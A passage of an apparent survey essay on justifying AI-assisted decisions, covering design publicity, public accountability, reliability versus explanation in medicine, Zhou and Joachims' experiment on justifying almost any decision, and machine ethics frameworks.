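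The design could help most when a doctor disagrees with a model that is usually right. If she has rechecked her reasoning and found no mistake, the model's track record doesn't help her find what she might have missed, but an argument could draw her attention to something she overlooked in the notes.

The second model could produce a respectable reason for every output, including discriminatory ones. For example, a bank's first model might in effect reject white applicants with credit scores below 650 and Black applicants with scores below 700. A cautious bank could defend either cut-off. A Black applicant with a score of 680 would get a sensible reason for his rejection and never learn that a white applicant with the same score got the loan. Defenders of the design recommend regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent with one another. This could work if each justification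 has to state a definite standard, such as a cut-off of 700, because auditors can't compare standards if applicants are told only that their scores were too low.

### Publishing a system's goals and choices

Loi and colleagues propose what they call *design publicity*, which concerns the system as a whole. Its developers and operators would publish four things:

- the goal of the system and why it is worth pursuing, along with any constraints, such as fairness
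- how they translated the goal and the constraints into something a computer can measure
- how well the system performed, on what data, and how they tested it
- proof that they apply the same system to everyone

One example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal is to prevent an attack without discriminating or causing too much disruption. To make this goal measurable, the vendor treats wrongly admitting a terrorist as no worse than wrongly excluding a fan, and trains the system to be right as often as possible. It measures fairness by whether error rates are equal across race and gender groups.

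Publishing the second item would let outsiders find a serious flaw. If 50,000 people come to a match and one is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in is right 99.998 per cent of the time. Security experts could object that missing a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan, without knowing anything about the network that compares the faces. Loi and colleagues want the people responsible to state their choices openly, so that the public can criticise those choices and demand changes, but they don't expect publication to convince everyone.

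The fourth item partly answers the objection about judges, because it ties the stated reasons to what the system does in every case. Loi and colleagues cite work suggesting that an operator could prove that it followed the same rules throughout without revealing them. They want an operator that retrains its model to announce the change and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

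### Answering to the public

Publishing information doesn't oblige anyone to defend it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, wants the officials who buy and run government systems to justify them to citizens, in forums where citizens can question the officials and have them sanctioned. Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials might justify:

- the decision in an individual case
- the rule or algorithm
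- the choice of what the system should optimise
- how the system was trained and how well it does
- its effects on society

Technical methods concentrate on the individual case and the algorithm, but Pamuk thinks officials should focus on the system's aims, design and effects. If a child-protection score depends on a parent's postcode or shopping habits, no amount of technical detail will make this seem an appropriate basis for an investigation. Officials can, however, say what they wanted the score to achieve, which errors they considered worse, and which families it has affected.

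Pamuk illustrates the difference with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk of maltreatment for children referred to a screening centre in Pennsylvania. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool worsens racial disparities. According to Pamuk, nobody has publicly defended the choices and trade-offs in its design to the families most affected.

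Pamuk's success story involves the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades, which decide university places, after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government said it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to past averages. Public anger followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. In Pamuk's view, the algorithm was legal, so a purely legal review would have missed what people objected to.

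This is good evidence that the public can judge a system's aims without technical expertise, but weaker evidence that official justifications make a difference. Students could see that their grades had dropped, and they would probably have protested even if ministers had said nothing. People who are refused a visa or benefit usually can't compare results with a large group of others in the same position.

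### Justifying a decision to the person affected

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose giving information about a system's aims directly to the people it affects. They want justifications to state norms and values, include several points of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. They expressly exclude machine-generated text that merely rationalises an output.

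Kolářová and Schmude mock up two information sheets for a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said it had followed. They suggest adding another sheet on whether the agency met those principles in practice. Jobseekers would need that sheet most, because it could reveal that the agency had not met them. Kolářová and Schmude insist that institutions must remain responsible for checking their own systems, since individual complaints can't fix a systemic fault.

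Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, go further and make the recipient's reasoned acceptance central to the purpose of justification. They draw on Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through argument, to distinguish four kinds of justification. They apply this distinction to French university admissions, where the national platform Parcoursup has handled first-year places since 2018 and another, Monmaster, handles places on master's courses.

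| Kind of justification | What it appeals to | Why it fails rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sound science and engineering | They want advice on where to apply, not details of a matching algorithm |
| Norm-oriented | Laws or moral standards | The system may be legal, but they believe good students deserve the course they choose |
| Expressive | Values the recipient shares | Officials value efficiency, while applicants want recognition of their merit |
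| Communicative | An exchange of arguments | They get standard replies and little chance to respond |

Tajouri and colleagues think the communicative kind is the most promising where the two sides' interests conflict, as they do here. It also takes a lot of work. Parcoursup leads to about 23,000 appeals a year to regional authorities, and a single university department may get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period. The analysis relies on surveys and a book about people who contested their results, and nobody has tested whether real dialogue would make refusals more acceptable.

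The master's courses show what can go wrong when an institution chooses the reasons it gives to suit its audience. According to the book, regulations forbid selection by grades, but the director of one law programme said that it does so anyway. The platform then records that a rejected student's level was "satisfactory" while admitted students were "excellent". A student who wanted to become a notary, and had done internships in the profession, felt that nobody had considered them. A reviewer who read only the stated reason would have no cause to object, because the fault is that the programme actually selected by grades.

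Acceptance alone is a poor test of a justification. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company that rejects applicants from outside a wealthy district and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people might accept this reason, though the real aim could be to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Babic and colleagues argue that a decision can be wrong even if everyone agrees with it.

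The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it produces | For whom | When | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Wehnert) | Passages for and against a claim | A professional using the system | Before the professional decides | Software selects the passages |
| Second model | An argument for one output | The professional, perhaps also the decision subject | Between the output and the decision | Software |
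| Design publicity (Loi and colleagues) | Goals, measures, results and proof of consistency | The public | Before and during use | Developers and operators |
| System-level justification (Pamuk) | A defence of the system's aims and effects | Citizens | Mainly once it is in use | Officials |
| Information sheets (Kolářová and Schmude) | The norms behind the system, open to challenge | Decision subjects | Before or after a decision | The institution |
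| Dialogue (Tajouri and colleagues) | Replies to a person's own objections | Decision subjects | After a decision | The institution |

### One decision or the whole system

Loi and colleagues argue that justifying a system also justifies its individual decisions, including the mistaken ones. They borrow the idea from John Rawls, who held that if institutions are just and officials apply them consistently, the shares people end up with are also just. Every predictive system will sometimes be wrong, because perfect information doesn't exist, or collecting it would be too expensive or intrude too much on privacy. A borrower who would have repaid her loan may ask the bank to make an exception for her. But if the bank did this for everyone who asked, the system could no longer achieve the goal that justified it.

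They give the example of a hospital that uses a lottery to allocate a scarce life-saving treatment, and then sets the lottery aside for the head physician's son. This is plainly unfair. But a doctor who keeps a patient in hospital because she knows something important that the model's data left out isn't favouring anyone, and she should do the same for any other patient in that position. Even if the system is justified, that doesn't justify following it when someone has good evidence that it is wrong about a particular person.

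Babic and colleagues allow for both levels, depending on the stakes. They think it would be silly to require a justification for each stock trade an algorithm makes. But a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal a court's decision.

### Process or outcome, before or after

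Babic and colleagues also decline to choose between process and outcome. They imagine that the hospital in the flu outbreak notices the racial imbalance and switches from treating the sickest to treating the poorest. The treated patients might then be racially balanced overall, but the hospital would have to admit and defend changing its rule halfway through. Loi and colleagues have a neater answer, in which a system's overall results justify its rules and consistent use of the rules justifies each decision. This works only if the operator keeps checking the results.

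Babic and colleagues see no problem in writing justifications after the decision, because a consideration can favour a decision whether or not anyone had thought of it. This is correct for assessing the decision, but they also hope that having to justify decisions will check the powerful and make society stop and think, and for those purposes timing matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* draws on a distinction by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock between people who know before deciding that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, and people who are asked to only after deciding. Someone who has already decided and knows what the audience wants to hear can just say that.

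Ideally, an institution would publish its standards before it uses a system and apply them to cases afterwards. If the hospital in Tom's case had announced that it would rank patients by expected benefit, he could have checked his place against that rule, and the hospital couldn't have later justified his place by appealing to coin flips instead.

### Written by machines or by people

Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justification. They argue mainly that facts about the world can't determine which moral principles to adopt, and that machines are better at retrieving facts than at choosing between competing values. A machine could find out what most people think, but majorities have been badly wrong, as they were wherever most people supported slavery. Others disagree, at least about who should write individual justifications, and favour having a second model argue for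 the first model's output.

The argument from values supports a narrower conclusion than Babic and colleagues draw. It is a good reason for people to choose the principles, but it doesn't rule out software applying principles that people have already chosen, for instance by checking whether a patient's notes mention anyone at home. Where principles conflict, as they do over Tom's place in the queue, applying them involves choosing between values again, so a person should decide.

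Persuasion is also a practical worry. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Machine-written arguments for or against an answer shifted people's ratings, even though people are supposed to be the experts on common sense. Language models' ratings were more sensitive to the arguments than people's, so using another model to check the justifications could make the problem worse.

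In a hospital, staff and patients could agree on the principles, software could gather the relevant facts from the notes and draft a justification, and a named doctor could adopt or reject the draft. The doctor would need enough time to check the draft against the patient's records, and the authority to overrule the model if she couldn't honestly defend its advice.

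## Whether justification adds anything to proven reliability

A doctor who checks draft justifications against patients' records has less time for other patients. On the reliability-first view, the hospital could instead spend the time and money this takes on testing the model, then follow its advice without requiring justifications once it had proved accurate enough. Buijsman (2026) argues against this view in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, but summarises it fairly: good outcomes are what matter, a sufficiently reliable system produces them, and explanations are at best a bonus.

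### The case for reliability alone

The history of medicine gives the best support for the view that proven reliability is enough. Doctors prescribe paracetamol and other drugs without fully understanding how they work. They used aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and after half a century they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients would have been worse off if doctors had waited to understand these drugs before prescribing them.

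Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on good-sounding reasons. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. They could have given any patient this coherent justification, and only a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than those who hadn't taken the supplements.

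Engineers can justify a bridge's design from theory because the theory of loads is nearly complete, but medical theory has large gaps, so a trial result is often better evidence than the reasons people offer for it. If a hospital chose a less accurate model because it came with reasons, some patients would go undiagnosed. Some supporters of the reliability-first view therefore call a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. This is a fair practical point, since an accurate tool helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but good trial results might also change what doctors prefer.

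Defenders of reliability reply that the pneumonia models in the asthma example predicted deaths under usual care, and that nobody had shown they could identify patients who would be safe at home. They would treat a model like a drug, approving it for one stated use, testing it for that use against ordinary care, and continuing to check it. A trial of the discharge advice would probably have exposed the asthma error, but it might have done so by sending asthmatic patients home. An expert who read the asthma rule could have removed it beforehand.

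In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the philosophical version of the view, which they call computational reliabilism. If an algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time, a doctor has good reason to believe its results, even if she can't follow how it works. But they distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A doctor might have excellent grounds to believe that a drug will add four months to a patient's life and still have to find out whether he wants to take it. They say reliable knowledge is necessary to justify what she does, but not sufficient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) challenge them on this gap in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* lists it among their critics' most prominent worries.

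### Accuracy and reliability

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*, adds that an accurate algorithm may not be reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 at telling the groups apart, on the same 0.5-to-1 measure as the pneumonia models. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

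Durán concludes that nobody has grounds to believe that someone is a criminal because of his face, however well the network sorts photographs. To count as reliable, an algorithm also needs support from sound scientific practice and from a research community able to reject bad results. Similarly, people trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute what those users report.

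This stricter definition makes the reliability-first view more plausible, but adopting it means conceding a lot to the other side. To reject the face classifier, experts have to know its inputs and judge whether those inputs are a sensible basis for the conclusion. They can do this without examining the network's internal workings. Babic and colleagues ask for much the same when they say that people can assess a black box by normative reasons. The main remaining dispute is whether each output needs reasons as well.

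### Robbins's objection

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that requiring explanations would make machine learning pointless. A bank that learns which considerations led its model to refuse a loan can judge the refusal only if it already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if it knows that, Robbins says, it can program them directly and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that people should decide which decisions require an explanation, such as refusing a loan, and not use machine learning for them.

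Babic and colleagues reply that one can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should get. A law school might agree to admit students only on their college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. This answers Robbins, but a simple weighted sum might well be enough for two considerations, so the example supports interpretable models better than it supports black boxes.

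People can also recognise a bad consideration without having a complete list of good ones. Most lung specialists would not have thought to write down that asthma must not lower a pneumonia patient's estimated risk, but they would object as soon as they saw a model lower the estimate for that reason.

In later work, Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sorts outputs by whether anyone can check them:

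| Kind of output | Example | How people can check it | What an explanation adds, according to Robbins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently checkable | This mole is cancerous | Biopsy | Ideas for research |
| Move in a game | A chess move | Whether it helps to win | Lessons for players |
| Choice of the best | The best job candidate | Nobody can, since a rejected candidate might have been better | Nothing useful, because the criteria themselves are in dispute |
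| Generated text or images | A draft letter | Whether it serves its purpose, and whether any facts in it are true | Little |

Robbins thinks that explanations from post hoc methods never have ethical value. On this view, a doctor who can biopsy a mole doesn't need to know why the algorithm flagged it. That conclusion seems too strong, because doctors will mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious or that the algorithm flags, so a melanoma it calls harmless may not be biopsied. A check can also come too late. The hospital will find out whether a pneumonia patient was well enough to go home only after she has left.

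Choices of the best are a bigger problem for the reliability-first view than Robbins's discussion suggests, because nobody can calculate how often a system is right without agreed right answers. A hospital's count of patients who died within thirty days will not show whether Tom deserved to be 57th in the queue for a kidney. Robbins observes that when a member of a hiring committee names a criterion, the others can reasonably ask why it matters. They are asking for a justification, which a more accurate model of the committee's past choices would not provide.

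### When two systems disagree

Suppose there are right answers, and System A gives them 99 per cent of the time but offers no reasons. System B is right 80 per cent of the time, and a second model writes a justification for each of its outputs. According to a common objection to justifiable AI, a doctor should follow A whenever the two disagree, so B's justifications add nothing useful.

If there are just two options, such as admitting a patient or sending her home, exactly one system is right whenever they disagree. If their errors are also independent, the odds in favour of A are

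$$\frac{P(\text{A right, B wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong, B right})}=\frac{0.99\times 0.20}{0.01\times 0.80}=24.75$$

or 24.75 to 1. The assumption of independence isn't doing much work here. The odds get longer if the systems tend to fail on the same cases, and they would still be 20 to 1 if A failed only on cases that B got right.

B's justification therefore has to favour B by more than 24.75 to 1 to outweigh the odds for A. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often convincing justifications come with right outputs than with wrong ones. Suppose doctors find the justification convincing for 90 per cent of B's right outputs and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. A convincing justification then favours B by only 1.5 to 1, so the odds still favour A by 16.5 to 1. For the odds to be even, doctors would have to find the justification convincing for only about 3.6 per cent of B's wrong outputs.

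If the hospital has only B, 100 outputs would divide up like this:

| | Convincing justification | Unconvincing justification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| B is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Share right | 86% | 50% | 80% |

A convincing justification raises confidence in B from 80 to only about 86 per cent. It would add nothing if B's justifications were convincing equally often for right and wrong answers, even if doctors liked reading them. An unconvincing justification is more informative, because it lowers confidence to 50 per cent. Doctors could catch eight of B's 20 errors by rechecking only the 16 cases with unconvincing justifications.

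The hospital could also attach the second model to A, since that model needs only an output to justify. At the same rates, about ten in 100 of A's outputs would come with unconvincing justifications, but only one in 26 of those outputs would be wrong. Doctors would recheck about 25 correct outputs for each error they found, so justifications become less useful for finding errors as systems improve.

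Defenders of justification reply that 99 per cent is an average, and that a justification may show why the current case is an exception. For example, A might recommend penicillin while B recommends a different antibiotic, citing a severe penicillin allergy recorded in the patient's notes. If the doctor opens the notes and finds the entry, she should follow B, because the entry changes the odds. If she had read only the justification, she would have had to allow for B having invented the allergy. A justification can outweigh a much better track record when it directs people to evidence they can check in the time they have.

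### Justifying almost any decision

Some defenders also argue that a justification for a wrong decision must contain a mistake in its facts or reasoning, which an expert could find. They cite evidence that language models make up more facts when prompted to defend a falsehood. But *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) shows that a justification can mislead without containing any false statements.

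Zhou and Joachims used public records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored, including whether each reoffended within two years. They set aside 1,235 defendants as test cases and searched the other 4,937 records for justifications. Each justification was a claim that people who share up to three features with the defendant are significantly more likely, or less likely, to reoffend than defendants overall. The features could be the current charge or any of several counts of past convictions, but not age, sex or race.

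Anyone who looked up one of these justifications in the records would find it true. But the computer had tried every combination of features and kept all those that passed a statistical test, so a dishonest official could choose whichever justification supported the decision. In 850 of the 1,235 test cases, there were valid justifications both for calling the defendant high-risk and for calling him low-risk.

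Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four systems: COMPAS, one that ranked defendants by race, one that predicted perfectly who would reoffend, and one that decided at random.

| System | Decisions with a supporting justification | Similar cases decided the same way | The same, if justifications may mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
| Racist | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
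| Random | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

The first column of figures shows that a single justification is weak evidence that a decision is right. The perfect system's decisions had support 91.7 per cent of the time but, by calculation from the same counts, the opposite decisions, all of them wrong, would have had support 77 per cent of the time. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, a justification of this kind would raise confidence in one of its decisions only to about 83 per cent.

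The next column shows whether audits for consistency would help, as defenders of machine-written justifications hope. For each justification, Zhou and Joachims found all the test cases it fitted and calculated the share that had received the same decision. The share was 62 per cent for the racist system and only 67 per cent for the perfect one. Justifications that mention at most three features can't capture every difference between defendants, so even an ideal system looks inconsistent, and auditors have no obvious threshold for telling a justification that simplifies from one that hides racial bias.

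The racist system stood out when Zhou and Joachims acted as auditors and wrote rival justifications that could mention race. Its score rose from 62 to 92 per cent, while the others hardly changed. To make this comparison, auditors need the records of many cases and decisions, but not the official justifications.

Zhou and Joachims assumed that a simple, true and relevant justification would satisfy people, but they didn't show theirs to defendants or judges. A defendant could fairly object that "people like you reoffend more than average" is a poor reason, and ask what rule the court applies to everyone. Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, but argue that requiring them at least forces those in power to say something others can examine. The experiment suggests that this works only if the people examining the justifications can see many cases at once.

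### What reliability figures leave out

Reliability figures can't show whether a system was given the right target. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues described an American algorithm that allocated healthcare resources according to patients' expected costs. It estimated costs accurately and without racial bias. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same costs, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

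Checking the model's predictions against more bills would not have shown whether cost was the right target. That depends on what the resources were for. If they should go to the patients in greatest need, cost was the wrong target. If they should go to those who would benefit most, cost might still be a good stand-in, provided that patients who use less care also benefit less from it. Choosing between need and benefit is a moral decision, and a hospital owes people a justification for whichever it chooses.

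A target that suits most patients can also be wrong for one of them. Suppose a model reliably picks the cancer treatment that gives patients the most quality-adjusted years of life. It recommends chemotherapy for a man who might gain a few years from it. The treatment would probably cause mouth ulcers and nausea, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. Chemotherapy could be the wrong choice for him even if the model is right about the years he would gain.

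Buijsman raises a different problem, which arises even if only outcomes matter. In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, so the accuracy of the decisions can differ from the system's. In one study that Buijsman describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. They scored 53.9 per cent, slightly below the 55.5 per cent of people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, telling people how accurate a model was barely changed how much they relied on it. They agreed with it 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85 per cent accurate system made less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate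 one.

These results show that proven reliability isn't enough, but they don't show that adding reasons would fix the problem. Trials of explanations so far give little ground for optimism. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short, and proposes giving AI supporting roles in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI's output. For example, software could point out an entry in the notes that a doctor had missed and leave the discharge decision to her.

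### Whether it matters how an output arose

Baum and colleagues (2022) and Schmidt and colleagues (2025) think people need to know how a system reached its output to know that the output is right. Baum and colleagues propose using a second model to present the considerations behind an output as if they were a person's reasons for the decision. The user can see that the decision is correct if these are good reasons for it, and should reject it if they aren't.

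Schmidt and colleagues add that a belief can be true and well supported but *unsafe*, meaning it could easily have been false. Suppose a bank says it refuses loans to everyone with a credit score below 700, but its model refuses Indian applicants below 710. By chance, no Indian applicant has yet scored between 700 and 710. The bank believes its model treats all applicants alike, and every past decision fits that belief. But if an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied tomorrow, the model would refuse them, contrary to the bank's belief.

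Defenders of justification use a similar example to argue the opposite. They think the bank's procedure is fair as long as its staff apply the stated rule, because a banker would notice if the model refused someone with a score of 705. This depends on the banker staying alert, and the recruiters with the better system did not.

A better reply to Baum and colleagues is that rejecting every output based on a stand-in would discard good advice. A model might recommend gentler treatment for the man with cancer partly because of his ethnic group, if many people in that group share his attitude to food. That is a bad reason, but the advice would still be right for him. This reply doesn't answer Schmidt and colleagues' concern, because a doctor who knew about the stand-in would take extra care with patients from the same group who would rather have the extra years.

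The reliability-first view can partly answer this concern. Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. A tester could expose the bank's hidden rule without looking inside the model, by inventing an Indian applicant with a score of 705. But testers can't try every possible applicant, and knowing how the model produces its outputs helps them choose which ones to try.

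### A test for justifications

Before buying a justification method, a hospital should decide what it wants the method to do. If the purpose is to catch errors, the hospital can set a numerical target. Suppose its model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and doctors find the justification unconvincing for 38 of the right outputs and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. By rechecking those 58 cases, the doctors could find 20 errors, compared with about three in 58 cases chosen at random. The hospital should also compare the method with a cheaper one, such as rechecking the 58 cases in which the model was least confident. If that finds as many errors, the hospital doesn't need justifications to catch them.

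To measure these rates, the vendor should have the second model argue both for and against discharge in the same old cases. Each doctor in the trial would get the patient's notes, a realistic amount of time, and one of the two arguments, without knowing whether it defends the right decision. Some arguments for the wrong decision should contain only true statements, because a method that catches only obvious errors would fail against the kind of justification Zhou and Joachims built. If doctors accept arguments for the wrong decision almost as often as arguments for the right one, the method has failed.

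If justifications are meant to show patients that the hospital treats them consistently, each one has to state a rule that staff can apply to other patients. Independent auditors then need confidential access to all the cases and decisions, not just those the vendor selects, so that they can test whether a rule that mentions race, age or postcode fits the decisions better than the stated one.

Once the method is in use, staff should recheck a random sample of the outputs whose justifications doctors found convincing, so the hospital can learn how many errors got through. The medical director should have to withdraw the justifications if they stop meeting their target, even if the model remains accurate enough to keep. None of these checks can show that the model has the right objective, so before the trial starts, a group that includes patients should hear the case for that objective and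 have the power to reject it.

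## Ethical AI: moral reasoning in machines and duties on their makers

When patients and staff reject a model's objective, they are doing the moral reasoning. Researchers in machine ethics want systems to do some of that reasoning. The other branch of ethical AI concerns the duties of the people who make those systems. Both branches have to cope with people continuing to disagree about what is right.

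### Four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor sorts machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people. Examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys in Qatar that reduced the use of exploited children in camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about many situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as normal adults do.

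The model that advises on discharging pneumonia patients is an ethical impact agent. If the hospital added a rule that the model must never recommend sending an asthmatic patient home, it would also become an implicit ethical agent. It would be an explicit ethical agent only if it weighed, for example, this patient's wish to stay against another patient's need for the bed.

Moor thinks researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents. Nobody knows whether a machine could be a full ethical agent. But a chess program plays well without consciousness, and Moor sees no reason why a machine couldn't make good moral decisions without it too. To test this, he would ask the machine to justify its decisions and compare its answers with those of good human decision-makers. This test is weaker than it seemed when he proposed it in 2009. Zhou and Joachims have since shown that a computer can find a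 true and respectable justification for almost any decision, and language models write persuasive ones on request.

Moor's other point, which has lasted better, is that a machine may be competent to make a decision that it still should not make. A robot might be able to work out what someone ought to eat for dinner, but she may reasonably prefer to choose for herself. Still, he thinks a competent machine might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more fairly than people did.

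### Rules that block or choose actions

Most early explicit ethical agents followed rules that people could read. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys the main ones. The first was probably the "ethical governor" that Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. It intercepts each proposal to use lethal force, gathers evidence about the situation, and checks the proposal against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war. It vetoes any proposal that breaks one. Otherwise it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with little other damage.

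Other designs choose between actions instead of vetoing them. GenEth learns from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. It scores each action on features such as privacy and patient safety, and it might learn to accept a large loss of privacy to avoid a small loss of safety. A "consequence engine" simulates the results of each action, including what people nearby are likely to do, so a robot can leave its task to intercept someone walking into danger. Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft, ranks flight plans by the rules they would break. Its developers used model checking, an automated way of proving how a program behaves, to show that Ethan would pick a rule-breaking plan only if every other plan was worse.

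Nobody can offer a guarantee like that for a large neural network. But Ethan's guarantee covers only the ranking. The planning software has to label each plan with the rules it would break, and if it overlooks a collision, Ethan will choose the wrong plan. The governor has the same weakness, because its developers assumed that it could identify targets accurately and supplied that information in their test scenarios. Dennis and Fisher say researchers have hardly explored how such systems should gather their evidence. In a hospital, gathering evidence is most of the work. A rule against sending home a patient who has nobody to look in on her is easy to write, but her notes may not record who lives with her.

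Someone also has to choose the rules. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes an example with two patients. One is on life support, and his organs could save five people. The other needs very expensive pain medication. The researchers wrote several candidate ethical codes, from a harsh one that ends the first patient's life support and delays the second patient's drugs to a benevolent one that does neither. Logic software can work out each code's consequences, which may help people see what they would be agreeing to, but they still have to judge which results are acceptable.

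### Moral limits that come with reasons

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, want to use the same reasoning to constrain a machine's actions and to explain them. They imagine a hospital robot that serves three patients and has to recharge its battery. Patients can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation, but it doesn't learn what they need until it arrives, because patients who could state a priority might all claim the highest. It has to decide whether to answer a call or recharge, knowing only how likely each kind of request is.

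A robot that only maximised expected benefit might walk away from a patient in cardiac arrest to recharge, because recharging would probably let it save more patients later. Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would call this wrong, and that nobody who saw it would trust the robot again. They propose a *deontic filter*, a ranked set of moral principles that removes impermissible options before the robot picks the most useful one left. If a request is an emergency, the robot must answer it. If the request is minor and the battery wouldn't last for the task and the journey back, the robot must recharge. Otherwise it may do either.

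This filter requires information about what the patient wants, which the robot lacks. Baum and colleagues therefore have the software go through every possible case and build an argument from each principle that would apply. The strength of an argument depends on how probable the case is and how important the principle is. Suppose the designers multiply the two. The battery is low, there is a 10 per cent chance that the call is an emergency, and the emergency principle has a weight of 20 against 1 for the recharging principle. The argument for answering then has a strength of 0.1 × 20 = 2, the argument for recharging has a strength of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the robot answers. If the emergency principle has a weight of 5 instead, the strength of the argument for answering falls to 0.5 and the robot recharges.

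The software stores these arguments, so anyone can later see why the robot went to the charger. Unlike a LIME explanation, the stored arguments produced the decision. But Baum and colleagues wanted hard guarantees, which are difficult to keep under uncertainty. With finite weights, the robot will sometimes leave a dying patient. If emergencies have infinite weight, the robot has to answer every call that has any chance of being an emergency, until its battery runs out.

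In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) suggest letting a black box propose actions. A separate governor would then search for a justification of each one in moral and legal rules that regulators had written in formal logic. They compare this to how people often act on intuition and find reasons later. They argue that society can ignore the original impulse as long as the action and the reasons meet its standards.

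This is close to the second-model design for justifiable AI, but a search through formal rules may find no reason for a discharge, and the hospital could then block it. A language model can always write something in favour. The advantage depends on the rules, because Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to include several moral traditions, and the more they include, the more actions at least one of them will support. They also suggest training a second neural network to produce the reasons, which would remove the advantage. Their paper is a research manifesto and reports no tests.

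### Training language models towards stated values

For language models, developers mostly rely on training instead of explicit rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution in training to create synthetic examples and to rank responses. To rank responses, the developer compares several answers to the same request by how well they fit the document, and training then makes answers like the better ones more likely. Anthropic's current constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but keeps a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

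OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It wants its models to follow a chain of command consisting of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. This limits the harm a model can do by acting on mistaken moral views. It also means that a model should follow a bad instruction from a hospital if the Spec allows it.

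*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. A company can use such tests to check whether its models behave as it intended. Whether the intended behaviour is right is a separate question, and people outside the company have at least as good a claim to answer it as the company does.

### Testing moral reasoning

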